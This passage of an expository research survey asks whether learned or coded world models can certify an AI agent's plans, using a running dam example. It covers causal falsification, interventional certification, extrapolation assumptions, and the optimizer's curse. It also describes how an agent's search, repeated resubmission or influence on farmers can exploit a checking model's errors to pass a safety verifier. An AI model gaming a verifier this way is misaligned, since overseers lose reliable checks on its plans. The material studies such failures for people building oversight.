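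Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, turn this into a general test. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular real process, such as a patient or a jet engine, that people use to predict how it will respond to interventions. Cornish and colleagues call a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, it gives the same distribution of outcomes as the real process would. They restate a standard result: if people did not always follow a given sequence of actions, the records do not determine what that sequence would lead to without further assumptions. The proof changes only what the sequence would have led to on the occasions when people did something else, which leaves the records unchanged.

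No amount of such data can therefore certify a twin, because an evaluator would have to use the data to establish a hypothesis that guarantees the twin is correct. Refuting a twin only requires showing that it fails a condition every correct twin must meet, such as having an average within the bounds.

Manski's bounds are wide for long sequences of actions, so Cornish and colleagues derived tighter ones that also use the observations made during the sequence. They follow each record for as long as the actual actions match the plan, and keep it only if the observations up to that point fall within chosen ranges. For example, doctors may rarely give a certain series of treatments to patients in general but give it quite often to patients whose blood pressure stays low after the first hour. The bounds for such a group can be much narrower. Cornish and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve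 on these bounds without adding assumptions.

They tried the test on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. For real data, they used the first four hours of records from 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, grouped into 25 combinations. They used 5% of the patients to choose which hypotheses to test and the other 11,094 to test them. Because the bounds require a worst case, they clipped each measurement to the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles in that 5%.

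This gave 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities, which they checked against 26,115 simulated patients. They corrected for the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5%. The data refuted the Pulse simulator on 10 of the 14 quantities. They rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses about chloride in the blood, 21 of 94 about sodium, 13 of 94 about potassium and 10 of 86 about skin temperature. The test was much weaker with Manski's original bounds, rejecting only one of 46 hypotheses about chloride and none about potassium. Pulse's errors were also consistent in direction, with values too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose, so its developers know where to look.

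A direct comparison with the records would have been misleading. In two cases involving bicarbonate in the blood, the test refuted the simulator in the case where its average was closer to the observed average. In the other case, the simulator survived the test despite the larger gap and may be correct. The dam model that ignores storms is an extreme example, since it matches the log exactly while the correct model's figures look wrong when compared with the log.

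Interventional correctness is a much stricter standard than adequacy for a purpose. Pulse could be wrong about chloride and still be adequate for a user who only needs blood pressure. Evaluators can choose to test only the outcome that matters for their purpose, which at the dam is overflow. But a narrow purpose doesn't remove the obstacle to certification. The simplified dam has one outcome and two actions, and evaluators still can't tell from its records which action is safer.

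Most of the 1,442 hypotheses were not refuted, but that doesn't show that the simulator is right about them. The method also assumes that the process will respond to actions after deployment as it did when the data were collected. An agent that persuades farmers to change their demand for water breaks that assumption, and then even a sound refutation may no longer apply.

### Certifying agreement by running trials

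If records can't certify a model, evaluators can test it with interventions, but they can't run every one. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (September 2026), Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues ask whether the interventions evaluators run can certify a model's behaviour under those they don't.

They first prove a limit on learning from records. Any two candidate models that fit the records may disagree on some share of the interventions of interest. For any learner that only observes, at least one candidate would, if true, make the learner's expected error at least half the largest such share. More data does not shrink this limit to zero if the disagreement concerns situations that the records never reach.

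Their procedure then works as follows:

1. List the interventions that are allowed, give each a cost according to how far it departs from the observed situation, and choose a maximum cost $R$.
2. Collect every candidate model that fits the records.
3. Find an allowed intervention with a cost of at most $R$ on which two candidates disagree. By default, take the cheapest.
4. Carry it out on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
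5. Repeat until no allowed intervention within the limit separates any two survivors.

If the true system was among the original candidates, it is also among those that remain. All the remaining candidates give the same results for every allowed intervention up to cost $R$, so they all match the true system on those interventions, even though the evaluators may not know which candidate it is. This resembles adequacy for a purpose, with the allowed interventions as the purpose.

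Suppose the engineers of the simplified dam open the gate on 120 days chosen at random. The storm model predicts about two overflows, the model in which the gate does nothing predicts four, and the model that ignores the weather predicts ten. Closing the gate on 120 random days would distinguish the storm model more clearly, because it predicts about 13 overflows while the other two predict four and three. But if the storm model is right, that trial causes about 13 real overflows. The published procedure avoids the noise in such counts by assuming that each answer is exact, or off by no more than a known amount.

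Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on neural networks that process images of three handwritten digits. One digit points to one of the other two, and the network has to determine whether the selected digit is 5 or more. Digits of 5 or more are reddish and lower ones greenish, so a network can succeed by using either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But they had learned to use colour, and when the researchers edited a single digit, for example by recolouring it, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer on 26% of edits. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edited images fell to 3%.

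The researchers then audited 18 networks on ten images each. They set $R = 0.5$, on a scale where turning a digit from fully green to fully red is a change of 1. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to issue a certificate, while random trials with the same stopping rule needed more than eight times as many. Every certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the candidates included the network's true mechanism. Beyond the limit $R$, the remaining candidates could still differ in any way.

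The condition about the candidates matters most. In three of the networks, the researchers added a hidden route that bypassed an internal unit every candidate relied on. They then allowed interventions on that unit and raised the limit to $R = 1$. The procedure issued a wrong certificate in 97% of runs, because it only looks for interventions on which the candidates disagree, and here they all made the same mistake. Twenty extra random trials exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. By the paper's formula, it takes about 300 random trials to have a 95% chance of catching a set of candidates that is wrong on 1% of allowed interventions.

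At the full-size dam, if every candidate left out farmers' demand for water, the candidates would have the same defect as those for the bypassed networks. Random trials could expose this defect only if the allowed interventions included one that affects demand, and the engineers would have to list those interventions before the agent thinks of sending a message.

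## What lets knowledge of tried actions carry over to untried ones?

Records of past actions can't settle what a new action would do, so engineers who want to predict its effects need an assumption that connects it to actions already tried. Some assumptions only correct the estimates for actions already in the log. Others extend to untried actions, but they rule out more of the ways the world could work.

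### Measuring the confounder

In the gate example, the log is misleading because it leaves out the storms. If the operators had written down each day's weather, the engineers could calculate the risk for stormy and calm days separately, and then average the two according to how common each kind of weather $w$ is. This is the adjustment formula:

$$P(\text{overflow} \mid do(\text{open})) = \sum_w P(w)\, P(\text{overflow} \mid \text{open}, w).$$

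For the open gate it gives $0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 0\% = 2.0\%$, and for the closed gate $0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 10.8\%$. These are the true effects. The raw average for the open gate was a misleading 8.2% because it gave storms a weight of 82%, their share of the days on which the gate was open, instead of 20%.

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) lists the conditions under which a learned transition gives the effect of an action. The action must have the same effect whoever chooses it, each action must have some chance of being taken in every relevant situation (positivity), and there must be no unmeasured confounder. Positivity only just holds at the simplified dam, where the gate was closed on 200 stormy days out of 10,000. If the operators had always opened it in storms, the engineers would have had no figure to replace the 50%. If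 the operators also considered how wet the soil was, recording the weather alone would not be enough to rule out confounding.

Adjustment therefore helps when an agent takes a familiar action for new reasons. It can't supply a figure for fully open gates at level 3, because the operators never tried that in any weather.

### Choosing actions at random

Engineers don't have to measure a confounder if they can stop it from influencing the action, for example by tossing a coin to set the gate. A milder version is to replace only some of the operators' choices with random ones.

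Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, trained world models on data from simulated tasks where several agents have to coordinate. The agents followed an expert policy with probability $1-\sigma$ and acted at random with probability $\sigma$. The models' errors under new policies shrank as $\sigma$ increased, by up to two orders of magnitude when the new policy was adversarial.

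Some models also received a causal graph learned from the data. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs predicted better, but only because more randomness improved both the graphs and the predictions. When the level of randomness, $\sigma$, was held fixed, graph quality and prediction quality were no longer correlated. The graph still helped when agents saw only part of their surroundings or moved to a new layout.

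Suppose the reservoir's engineers replaced 10% of the operators' choices with a random pick from the four settings. Each setting would then come up on at least 2.5% of days at every level. In a year with 100 days at level 3, the gates would be fully open on about two or three of those days. But a particular seven-day schedule made up entirely of settings the operators would never choose would come up about once in 160 billion weeks.

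### Mechanisms that stay the same

Engineers usually get from single days to whole schedules by assuming that each part of a system keeps working the same way when another part changes. At the dam, one mechanism turns rain into inflow, another turns the water level and gate setting into outflow, and a third combines inflow and outflow into tomorrow's level. If all three are stable in this way, engineers can study them separately and chain them together to predict a schedule that nobody has tried.

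The overheating gate motors break this assumption, because Monday's setting affects how the gate works on Friday. Engineers could restore it by adding the motors' temperature to the model, but they would first have to know that temperature matters.

Song and Cai propose a way of finding such connections between the parts of a system. Their method intervenes on one part, watches for a response in another, and adds a link when it detects one. They prove that the probability of missing any true link is at most

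$$|E|\, e^{-Nqr},$$

where $|E|$ is the number of true links, $N$ is the smallest number of trials for any of them, $q$ is the lowest probability that a trial really carries out the intervention, and $r$ is the lowest probability of detecting the response. With ten links, $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, it takes 53 trials per link to bring the bound below 5%. If nobody sends messages to farmers during the trials, or nobody records how much water the farmers take, then $q$ or $r$ is zero and no number of trials helps.

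### A stable street map and a model that got lost

Manhattan's streets are a very stable mechanism, since they stay the same whichever route a driver takes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used them in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to test whether a neural network could learn a map from directions alone. They based their data on New York taxi rides, wrote routes between 4,580 intersections as sequences of turns, and trained networks to predict the next turn. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

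They then forced detours, by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. Another network, trained on routes that wandered randomly, coped much better:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes after training on shortest routes | Valid routes after training on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
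| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Every detour was an ordinary turn onto a real street. But the first network was trained on shortest routes, which contain no wrong turns, so it had no examples of a driver recovering from one. The situation is similar when an agent uses familiar gate settings in an unfamiliar order.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the network trained on random routes contained streets running in impossible directions, and the researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

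Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) revised part of that diagnosis in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the internal workings of the network trained on random routes and found a highly faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was there. The problem was that the network sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on this map, mainly on long rides that were still far from their destination, with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go. These situations made up 0.1% of situations in training but 5.4% in a test with distant destinations. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for the correct position, the share of rides in that test without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

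The two networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. They concluded that the training data mattered most, which fits the result from the coordination tasks.

The taxi case means that a checking model can fail even when the world has a stable mechanism and the model has learned it. Unlike a table of probabilities, a neural network might lose track of the current situation and apply the right knowledge to the wrong one. An agent with long, unusual plans would create the conditions for this error more often than the training data did.

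### Effects that decompose

Engineers can also predict untried combinations of actions if they know which actions interact. Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, work out when experiments on some combinations determine the results of all the others. Their small example has three switches, each either off (0) or on (1), which gives eight settings. Switches 1 and 2 may interact, and so may 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 don't. If $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the positions of switches 1, 2 and 3, the probability of an outcome $x$ then splits into two unknown factors, $g$ and $h$:

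$$p(x; i,j,k) \propto g(x;i,j)\, h(x;j,k).$$

Nobody needs to know the factors, because they cancel when the results of experiments are multiplied and divided:

$$p(x;1,1,1) \propto \frac{p(x;1,1,0)\; p(x;0,1,1)}{p(x;0,1,0)}.$$

Suppose the switches operate equipment at a dam. The chance of an overflow is 1% with only switch 2 on, 2% with 1 and 2 on, and 3% with 2 and 3 on. For an overflow, the right-hand side is $0.02 \times 0.03 / 0.01 = 0.06$. For no overflow, it is $0.98 \times 0.97 / 0.99 \approx 0.96$. Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives a 5.9% chance of an overflow with all three switches on, a combination nobody has tried.

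The general theorem makes several assumptions:

- The engineers know which switches may interact, and the pattern of interactions can be arranged as a tree of overlapping groups.
- For each group of interacting switches, they have tried every combination with all other switches off, often enough to know the probabilities.
- Every setting allows the same set of possible outcomes, although the probabilities may differ.

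If ten switches in a row interact only with their neighbours, engineers can work out the results of all 1,024 settings from 20 of them. The savings shrink as more switches interact. If any two of the three switches may interact, engineers need to test seven of the eight settings, and if all three may interact jointly, they need to test all eight.

In the small example, the experiments cover six of the eight settings. The other two have switches 1 and 3 both on, so the experiments can't reveal whether those switches interact. The engineers need another way to know that, perhaps because the two pieces of equipment have nothing in common. The assumption about possible outcomes is also a strong one for a safety check, because it rules out any combination causing a kind of failure that no other setting could cause.

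### Predicting untried gene changes

Biologists have tested this kind of extrapolation on a large scale. They can turn individual genes in a cell up or down and measure how the activity of all the other genes changes, but there are far too many pairs of genes to test every one. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

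*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) compared seven such models with much simpler methods. One test used data from a line of leukaemia cells in which experimenters had made 100 genes more active individually and 124 more active in pairs. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. The simplest serious alternative added the effects of the two single genes and used no data on pairs.

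All seven models had substantially larger errors than simple addition. The researchers found interactions, where a pair's effect differs from the sum of its parts, in 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. None of the models was better at finding these than a rule that always predicts no change.

In a second test, the models predicted the effects of changing single genes that were missing from the training data. No deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average effect of the genes in the training data. The best method was a linear model first trained on experiments with the same kinds of gene changes in another cell line. Training first on large collections of undisturbed cells helped much less.

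Other researchers have disputed how far this result extends. In October 2025, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributed the poor results largely to how critics had measured error. With better-calibrated measures on 14 datasets, deep models beat the average and linear methods, and sometimes addition.

*Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 600 models. The results on the dataset of gene pairs were similar to the critics', but larger datasets, with about 2,000 gene changes in each of four cell lines, showed clear differences between models. The best models used existing knowledge about genes, such as networks of known interactions. In one cell line, the best of them closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the limit set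 by experimental error, using a very simple method that predicts a new gene will behave like the most similar tried genes. Knowing how a new action relates to tried ones therefore mattered more than using an elaborate model.

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 methods and 25 datasets. For pairs of genes, addition and linear models often still performed best when the training data included changes to one or both genes alone. How well the models did also depended on the measure of success. When they predicted the activity of all genes after an untried change, the correlation with the truth was above 0.95 for most datasets, largely because most genes hardly respond. Yet most methods could not reliably identify which genes had changed.

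*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, describes the dispute as unresolved and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended application. This is the adequacy-for-purpose view, though the review doesn't use the term. Simple addition looks much worse when judged by a verifier's purpose. It is accurate on average because interactions are rare, but it can never predict one. The dangerous interactions, in which two changes together do more than the sum of their separate effects, made up only 0.6% of the measurements that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined. The deep models they tested rarely predicted such interactions and were usually wrong when they did. Two gate settings that are harmless alone but jam the gate when combined would be an interaction of this kind.

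### Extending a response curve

When an action has a size, such as how far a gate opens, engineers may be able to extrapolate from the sizes they have tried. The simplest way is to assume a limit on how fast the effect changes. If the overflow risk is 0.2% with the gate 50% open, and each further 10 percentage points of opening changes the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, then the risk at 70% open is at most 0.4%. The range of possible risk widens with distance from the tried values, and someone has to justify the assumed limit.

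Physics can justify a more precise curve. The flow through an underwater opening is proportional to its area and to the square root of the depth of water above it, so four times the depth gives twice the flow. Engineers can use this formula for depths they have never recorded. But if the gate rises clear of the water, the flow follows a different law, and the formula fails however well it fitted the earlier data.

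Sometimes natural variation can stand in for untried actions. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study a setting where an action $A$ shifts some intermediate quantity $Z$, which in turn affects the outcome $Y$:

$$Z = M A + V, \qquad Y = \ell(Z) + U.$$

Here $M$ is a fixed matrix, $\ell$ may be any curve, and $V$ and $U$ are random influences that may be related to each other but not to the action. The paper proves that fitting $Y$ to the tried values of $A$ isn't enough to predict $Y$ at untried ones, because two systems can agree at every tried value and still differ elsewhere. The measurements of $Z$ provide the missing information.

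For example, suppose $A$ is the amount of water released from the dam, $Z$ is the flow in the river below, and $Y$ is the damage to the banks. The operators have made only small releases, but on some wet days side streams swelled the river as much as a large release would on a dry day. Engineers can use those days to learn how much a high flow damages the banks, once they have corrected for other effects of wet weather. They also know how much each unit of release adds to the flow, so they can predict the damage from a release larger than any on record.

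This works if $Z$ changes linearly with the action, even outside the tried range, and if $V$ can take every possible value. A real river meets the second condition only approximately, since the records contain no flow higher than the worst flood. Saengkyongam and colleagues also show how to recover $Z$ when it is observed only through other measurements, such as images, though they tested the method only on synthetic data.

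### When people respond to the policy

Mechanisms that involve people are often less stable than rivers. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this point about the models governments used to compare economic policies, in an argument now known as the Lucas critique. The models' equations described how people had behaved under past policies, but people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so the equations may no longer hold. For example, past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. If a government then raises inflation on purpose, workers and firms may come to expect it and set wages and prices to match, and the gain in jobs disappears.

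At the reservoir, the farmers are in the same position. The formula that Ghosh and colleagues use for several agents helps to show which part of a prediction fails. If $a$ is the dam agent's action, $b$ is what the farmers do, $H$ is the history so far and $s'$ is the next state, then under their assumptions

$$P(s' \mid do(a), H) = \sum_b P(s' \mid a, b, H)\, P(b \mid H).$$

The first factor describes the reservoir and the second describes the farmers. Suppose that under a certain gate schedule, the monthly risk of an overflow is 1% if the farmers irrigate and 11% if they don't. If they irrigate in 80% of months, the overall risk is $0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 11\% = 3\%$. But suppose the agent's habit of holding back water in spring leads the farmers to plant crops that need less water, and they then irrigate in only 20% of months. The risk is then 9%, even though the reservoir works as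 before.

Random trials could easily miss this. Farmers won't change their crops after one randomly chosen day of closed gates, but they may if they notice a pattern over several seasons. Engineers could therefore learn the correct effect of one day's setting and still be wrong about the effect of a year-long policy. To measure the farmers' response, the engineers would have to keep one policy in place for years, but the agent may change its policy every month.

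Lucas's critique led economists to model what people want and are able to do, and to use those models to derive how people would respond to a new policy. Engineers could model the farmers in the same way, but would still be relying on a stable mechanism, in this case the farmers' preferences and how they form expectations. An agent that can write to the farmers may be able to change those too.

### Which new questions each assumption can answer

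The assumptions differ in how far they extend to an untried setting, an untried sequence of familiar settings, and an action that works through a variable the model lacks:

| Basis for the prediction | Untried setting | Untried sequence | Missing variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured confounder | No | Only by chaining days with stable mechanisms | No |
| Stable mechanisms | Only if a known mechanism covers it | Yes, if the model includes everything that carries over between days | No |
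| Effects that decompose | Only as a combination of tried parts | Yes, if the engineers know which steps interact | No |
| Response curve | Yes, while the same law holds | Only by chaining days with stable mechanisms | No |
| Deliberate experiment | Yes, by trying it | Yes, for the sequences tried | Yes, if the experiment includes the action and lasts long enough |

Engineers can combine these. For example, a physical formula could cover full opening at level 3, and stable mechanisms could then extend that result to a month-long schedule. But no combination of the first four covers a message to the farmers, because each starts from a list of variables that doesn't include the farmers' demand. An experiment could reveal the message's effect even if the model has no entry for demand, since the engineers would see the water rise.

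## How well do learned world models hold up when an optimiser picks the questions?

Even if the engineers have found assumptions that extend the reservoir model to new gate schedules, and its predictions are right on average, it may be wrong about the schedules the agent proposes. An optimiser (any procedure that searches for the option with the best score) picks a plan because the model predicts a good result. The model may predict a good result because the plan is good or because the model underestimates the plan's risk, and a longer search finds more plans of both kinds.

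### Picking the best of many predictions

Suppose 1,000 year-long gate schedules would all supply the same amount of water, and each has a true overflow risk of 0.3%. The limit is 0.1%, so the verifier should reject every one. The model's estimate for each schedule has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points. Engineers who checked schedules at random would find that the model overestimates the risk as often as it underestimates it, usually by very little.

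The agent submits the schedule with the lowest predicted risk. Among 1,000 normal errors, the lowest averages about 3.2 standard deviations below zero. The model's estimate for the chosen schedule is therefore around $0.3\% - 3.2 \times 0.07\% \approx 0.08\%$, and the verifier approves it. This can happen without the agent knowing about the error or intending any harm, because the estimates in this example differ only in their errors. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

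Plans also differ in their true risk, so a search finds some that really are safer. If the true risks vary as much as the model's errors do, and both are normally distributed, then on average half of the best-looking plan's apparent advantage is real. Engineers could correct the estimate by halving that advantage, but they would need to know how large the model's errors are for the kind of plan the search picks, and they know this mainly for plans like those in the log.

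Assuming normally distributed errors is also optimistic, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the model is badly wrong about one schedule in 500. Engineers who check 100 random schedules then have an 82% chance of finding none of the bad ones, but a search through 1,000 will come across about two.

The same arithmetic applies to a checker that only approves or rejects plans. If it passes 0.1% of unsafe plans, it works well for a single plan. But if it judges 1,000 unsafe plans independently, the chance that it passes at least one is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

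| Number of plans | Expected error of the best-looking plan, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one unsafe plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | over 99.9% |

### When errors are not independent

Two schedules that differ on a single day will share most of their error, so luck raises the top score less when a search covers near-copies. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected error of the best-looking plan among 1,000 is $3.2\sqrt{1-\rho}$ standard deviations. That is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.5, 1.0 for 0.9, and 0 if all the errors are identical.

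If the checker's errors are completely dependent on one another, the chance that any unsafe plan passes in 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to 0.1%. The expected number that pass is still one, because in that 0.1% of cases all 1,000 would pass. An error caused by a missing variable, such as the farmers' demand for water, could behave like this because it affects almost every schedule in the same direction.

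The agent may also plan with a world model of its own. Suppose it uses that model to score 1,000 equally good plans and submits only the one that scores highest. If the two models' errors have correlation $r$, the checking model's expected error on the submitted plan is $3.2r$ standard deviations. The checking model is therefore unbiased if the errors are uncorrelated, but its expected error is 2.6 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.8, as it might be if both models learned from the same log. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of world-model safety, says more generally that a model's value as evidence about a policy depends partly on its independence from the system under evaluation. Resubmissions must also be limited, because an agent that can keep proposing plans until one passes selects for the checking model's own errors.

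### A proof that imperfect models misrank policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general result about when a model ranks policies wrongly. It calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real world. In principle, an imperfect model could avoid this by rating two policies as equal when one is slightly better. However, the paper proves that if the available policies include some policy and every small adjustment of its action probabilities, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real world does, or either the model or the real world rates them all as equal.

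The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change improves the true score but lowers the model's score, the policies before and after it form such a pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two scores rise and fall together, and the paper shows that they then rank all the policies identically. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, are kept. The theorem doesn't cover a finite list of policies, such as the million or so gate policies without randomness, but such a list has no general guarantee against these pairs either.

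Ranking two policies in the wrong order matters to a gatekeeper when its risk limit lies between their true risks. The gatekeeper should then pass the safer policy and reject the other, but if it relies on a model that ranks them the wrong way round, it will get at least one of those decisions wrong.

The theorem counts even a negligible misranking, so the paper also bounds how large one can be. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in the probability of any event on the next day, and give each day a score between 0 and 1. If the planner looks about $H$ days ahead, rearranging the paper's formula shows that the model and the real world can't disagree about a ranking by more than

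$$\varepsilon = \frac{\delta H(H-1)}{1+\delta(H-1)}$$

points in each direction. With $\delta$ at 1%, this is 0.8 points out of a possible 10 for a ten-day horizon, and 50 out of 100 for a hundred-day one. To keep it to one point over 365 days, $\delta$ would have to be below about 7.5 in a million. These are worst cases and many models will do much better, but the paper proves that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the model. The results cover worlds with a finite number of states and actions.

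### High scores in a learned game

The classic demonstration comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. They recorded a random policy playing a level of the computer game Doom 10,000 times. In this level, the player has to dodge fireballs. They trained a neural network on the recordings to model the game, then trained a small controller entirely inside that model. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They expected training inside the model to work if the model was "sufficiently accurate for its purpose".

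A setting called the temperature determined how much randomness the model added to its predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

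A player making random moves scored 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model failed to shoot fireballs, so the controller learned to survive without facing any. Anyone who chose the temperature by the score inside the model would have picked the one that did worst in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and says the agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

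Adding randomness helped because the controller could no longer rely on one particular error in the model. Too much randomness made the model too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by testing the controllers in the real game, which is easy to do with Doom but not with a dam.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed set of records, have developed a more systematic remedy. They subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is unsure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives the general form as

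$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $u$ measures the model's uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Usually researchers train several models on the same records and let $u$ be the amount by which they disagree. An influential version, *MOPO* (2020), came with a guarantee that the resulting policy does about as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low, under assumptions that include a sound measure of uncertainty.

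The engineers at the dam might train five models. These would probably disagree about fully open gates at level 3, which the operators never tried, and the penalty would steer the agent away from that setting. But none of the models would include the farmers' demand for water, and all would repeat any distortion caused by the operators' reasons for choosing a setting. They could therefore agree closely on a wrong prediction, and the penalty would be small despite the error.

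Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tested the penalty on a four-legged walking robot, with five networks predicting its movements. The networks' disagreement rose with their real prediction errors, as the method requires. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards inside the model but failed outside it, and the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk. With $\lambda$ at 2.0 or more, the policies became too cautious to learn well. An intermediate value worked, and Li and colleagues ran a policy learned in this way on a real robot. In September 2026, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* repeated the set-up and again found that a stronger penalty lowered the reward inside the model and narrowed the gap between it and the reward outside.

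*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) questions whether such caution is necessary. Its opening example is a choice between two slot machines. In the recorded data, the first pays out half the time, and there are no records of the second. A learner with a strong enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first. The paper's alternative considers many possible models and seeks the best average result across them, so it tries the second machine briefly and then settles on the better one. Compared with always playing the first machine, this does slightly worse if the second is bad and much better if it is good.

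On 33 standard datasets, their method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. It simulated plans of 64 to 512 steps, although it still cut a simulation short when the models' disagreement passed a threshold. These results make a strong case against heavy penalties for games and simulated robots. But a safety certificate requires more than good average performance, and at a dam even briefly trying an unknown action can be dangerous.

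Recent work with robots suggests that exploitation of a model's errors is common but not inevitable. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual rewards differed little on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. The paper attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. *PlayWorld* (2026) used a learned video model to improve policies for a real robot. The policies often worked well on the robot even though the model had generated impossible events during training, but prolonged training made them fit the model's errors and get worse. The paper recommends using real trials to decide when to stop training early. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a second model to estimate how reliable each simulated sequence is, and gives unreliable sequences less weight.

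An agent running a dam could also replan each morning after reading the water level, which would keep small errors from accumulating. This helps the certifier less than the agent, because the certifier has to make a claim about the whole year.

### World models written as code

Learned networks make errors wherever they have little training data, but a program can encode a rule that holds everywhere. Language models can now write such programs quickly, so engineers might use them to produce checking models for many situations.

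In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, written descriptions of nine simple games and asked for formal models of the players, states, actions and probabilities. Each language model attempted each game three times. Of the 135 attempts, 134 passed a mechanical audit, which checked, for example, that the program ran and that probabilities added up to 1. But only 28 exactly matched the structure of the researchers' reference model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score was 0.37.

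The most common fault was added structure. One game allowed two levels of bid, and its description ruled out inventing others. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 produced four levels and expanded a compact game to 101 states. An optimiser searching that model would consider strategies that don't exist in the game. The researchers also ran an automatic checklist of required features, but it passed all 135 game models and so missed the added structure. On open-ended situations, such as deciding who gets scarce resources, four of the five language models more often left out structure that the researchers expected.

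A model that doesn't match the reference may still be adequate. Some of the situations can reasonably be formalised in several ways, and the measure penalises a model for splitting one state into two even if nothing else changes. It also compares only the first three moves. Djaffal and colleagues did not test whether the differences led a planner to worse decisions, which is the most important question when judging adequacy for a purpose. Their result does show that a model that runs without errors isn't necessarily faithful.

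Results are better where people can state the rules completely. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, had a language model write programs for three small worlds with known rules, such as a queue of patients. The accepted programs matched the true rules exactly in all 24 test runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each step directly didn't complete any run correctly. A correct program avoids the small errors that accumulate when a model predicts one step at a time.

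The hard part is knowing that a program is correct. Schwoebel and colleagues accepted a program if it ran and respected certain declared conditions, such as a quantity never falling below zero. When they had a weak language model write the programs, every program passed this check, yet none followed the true rules in every case. They could discover this because they already had the true rules, which nobody has for a dam surrounded by farmers.

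### Robot policies inside a video model

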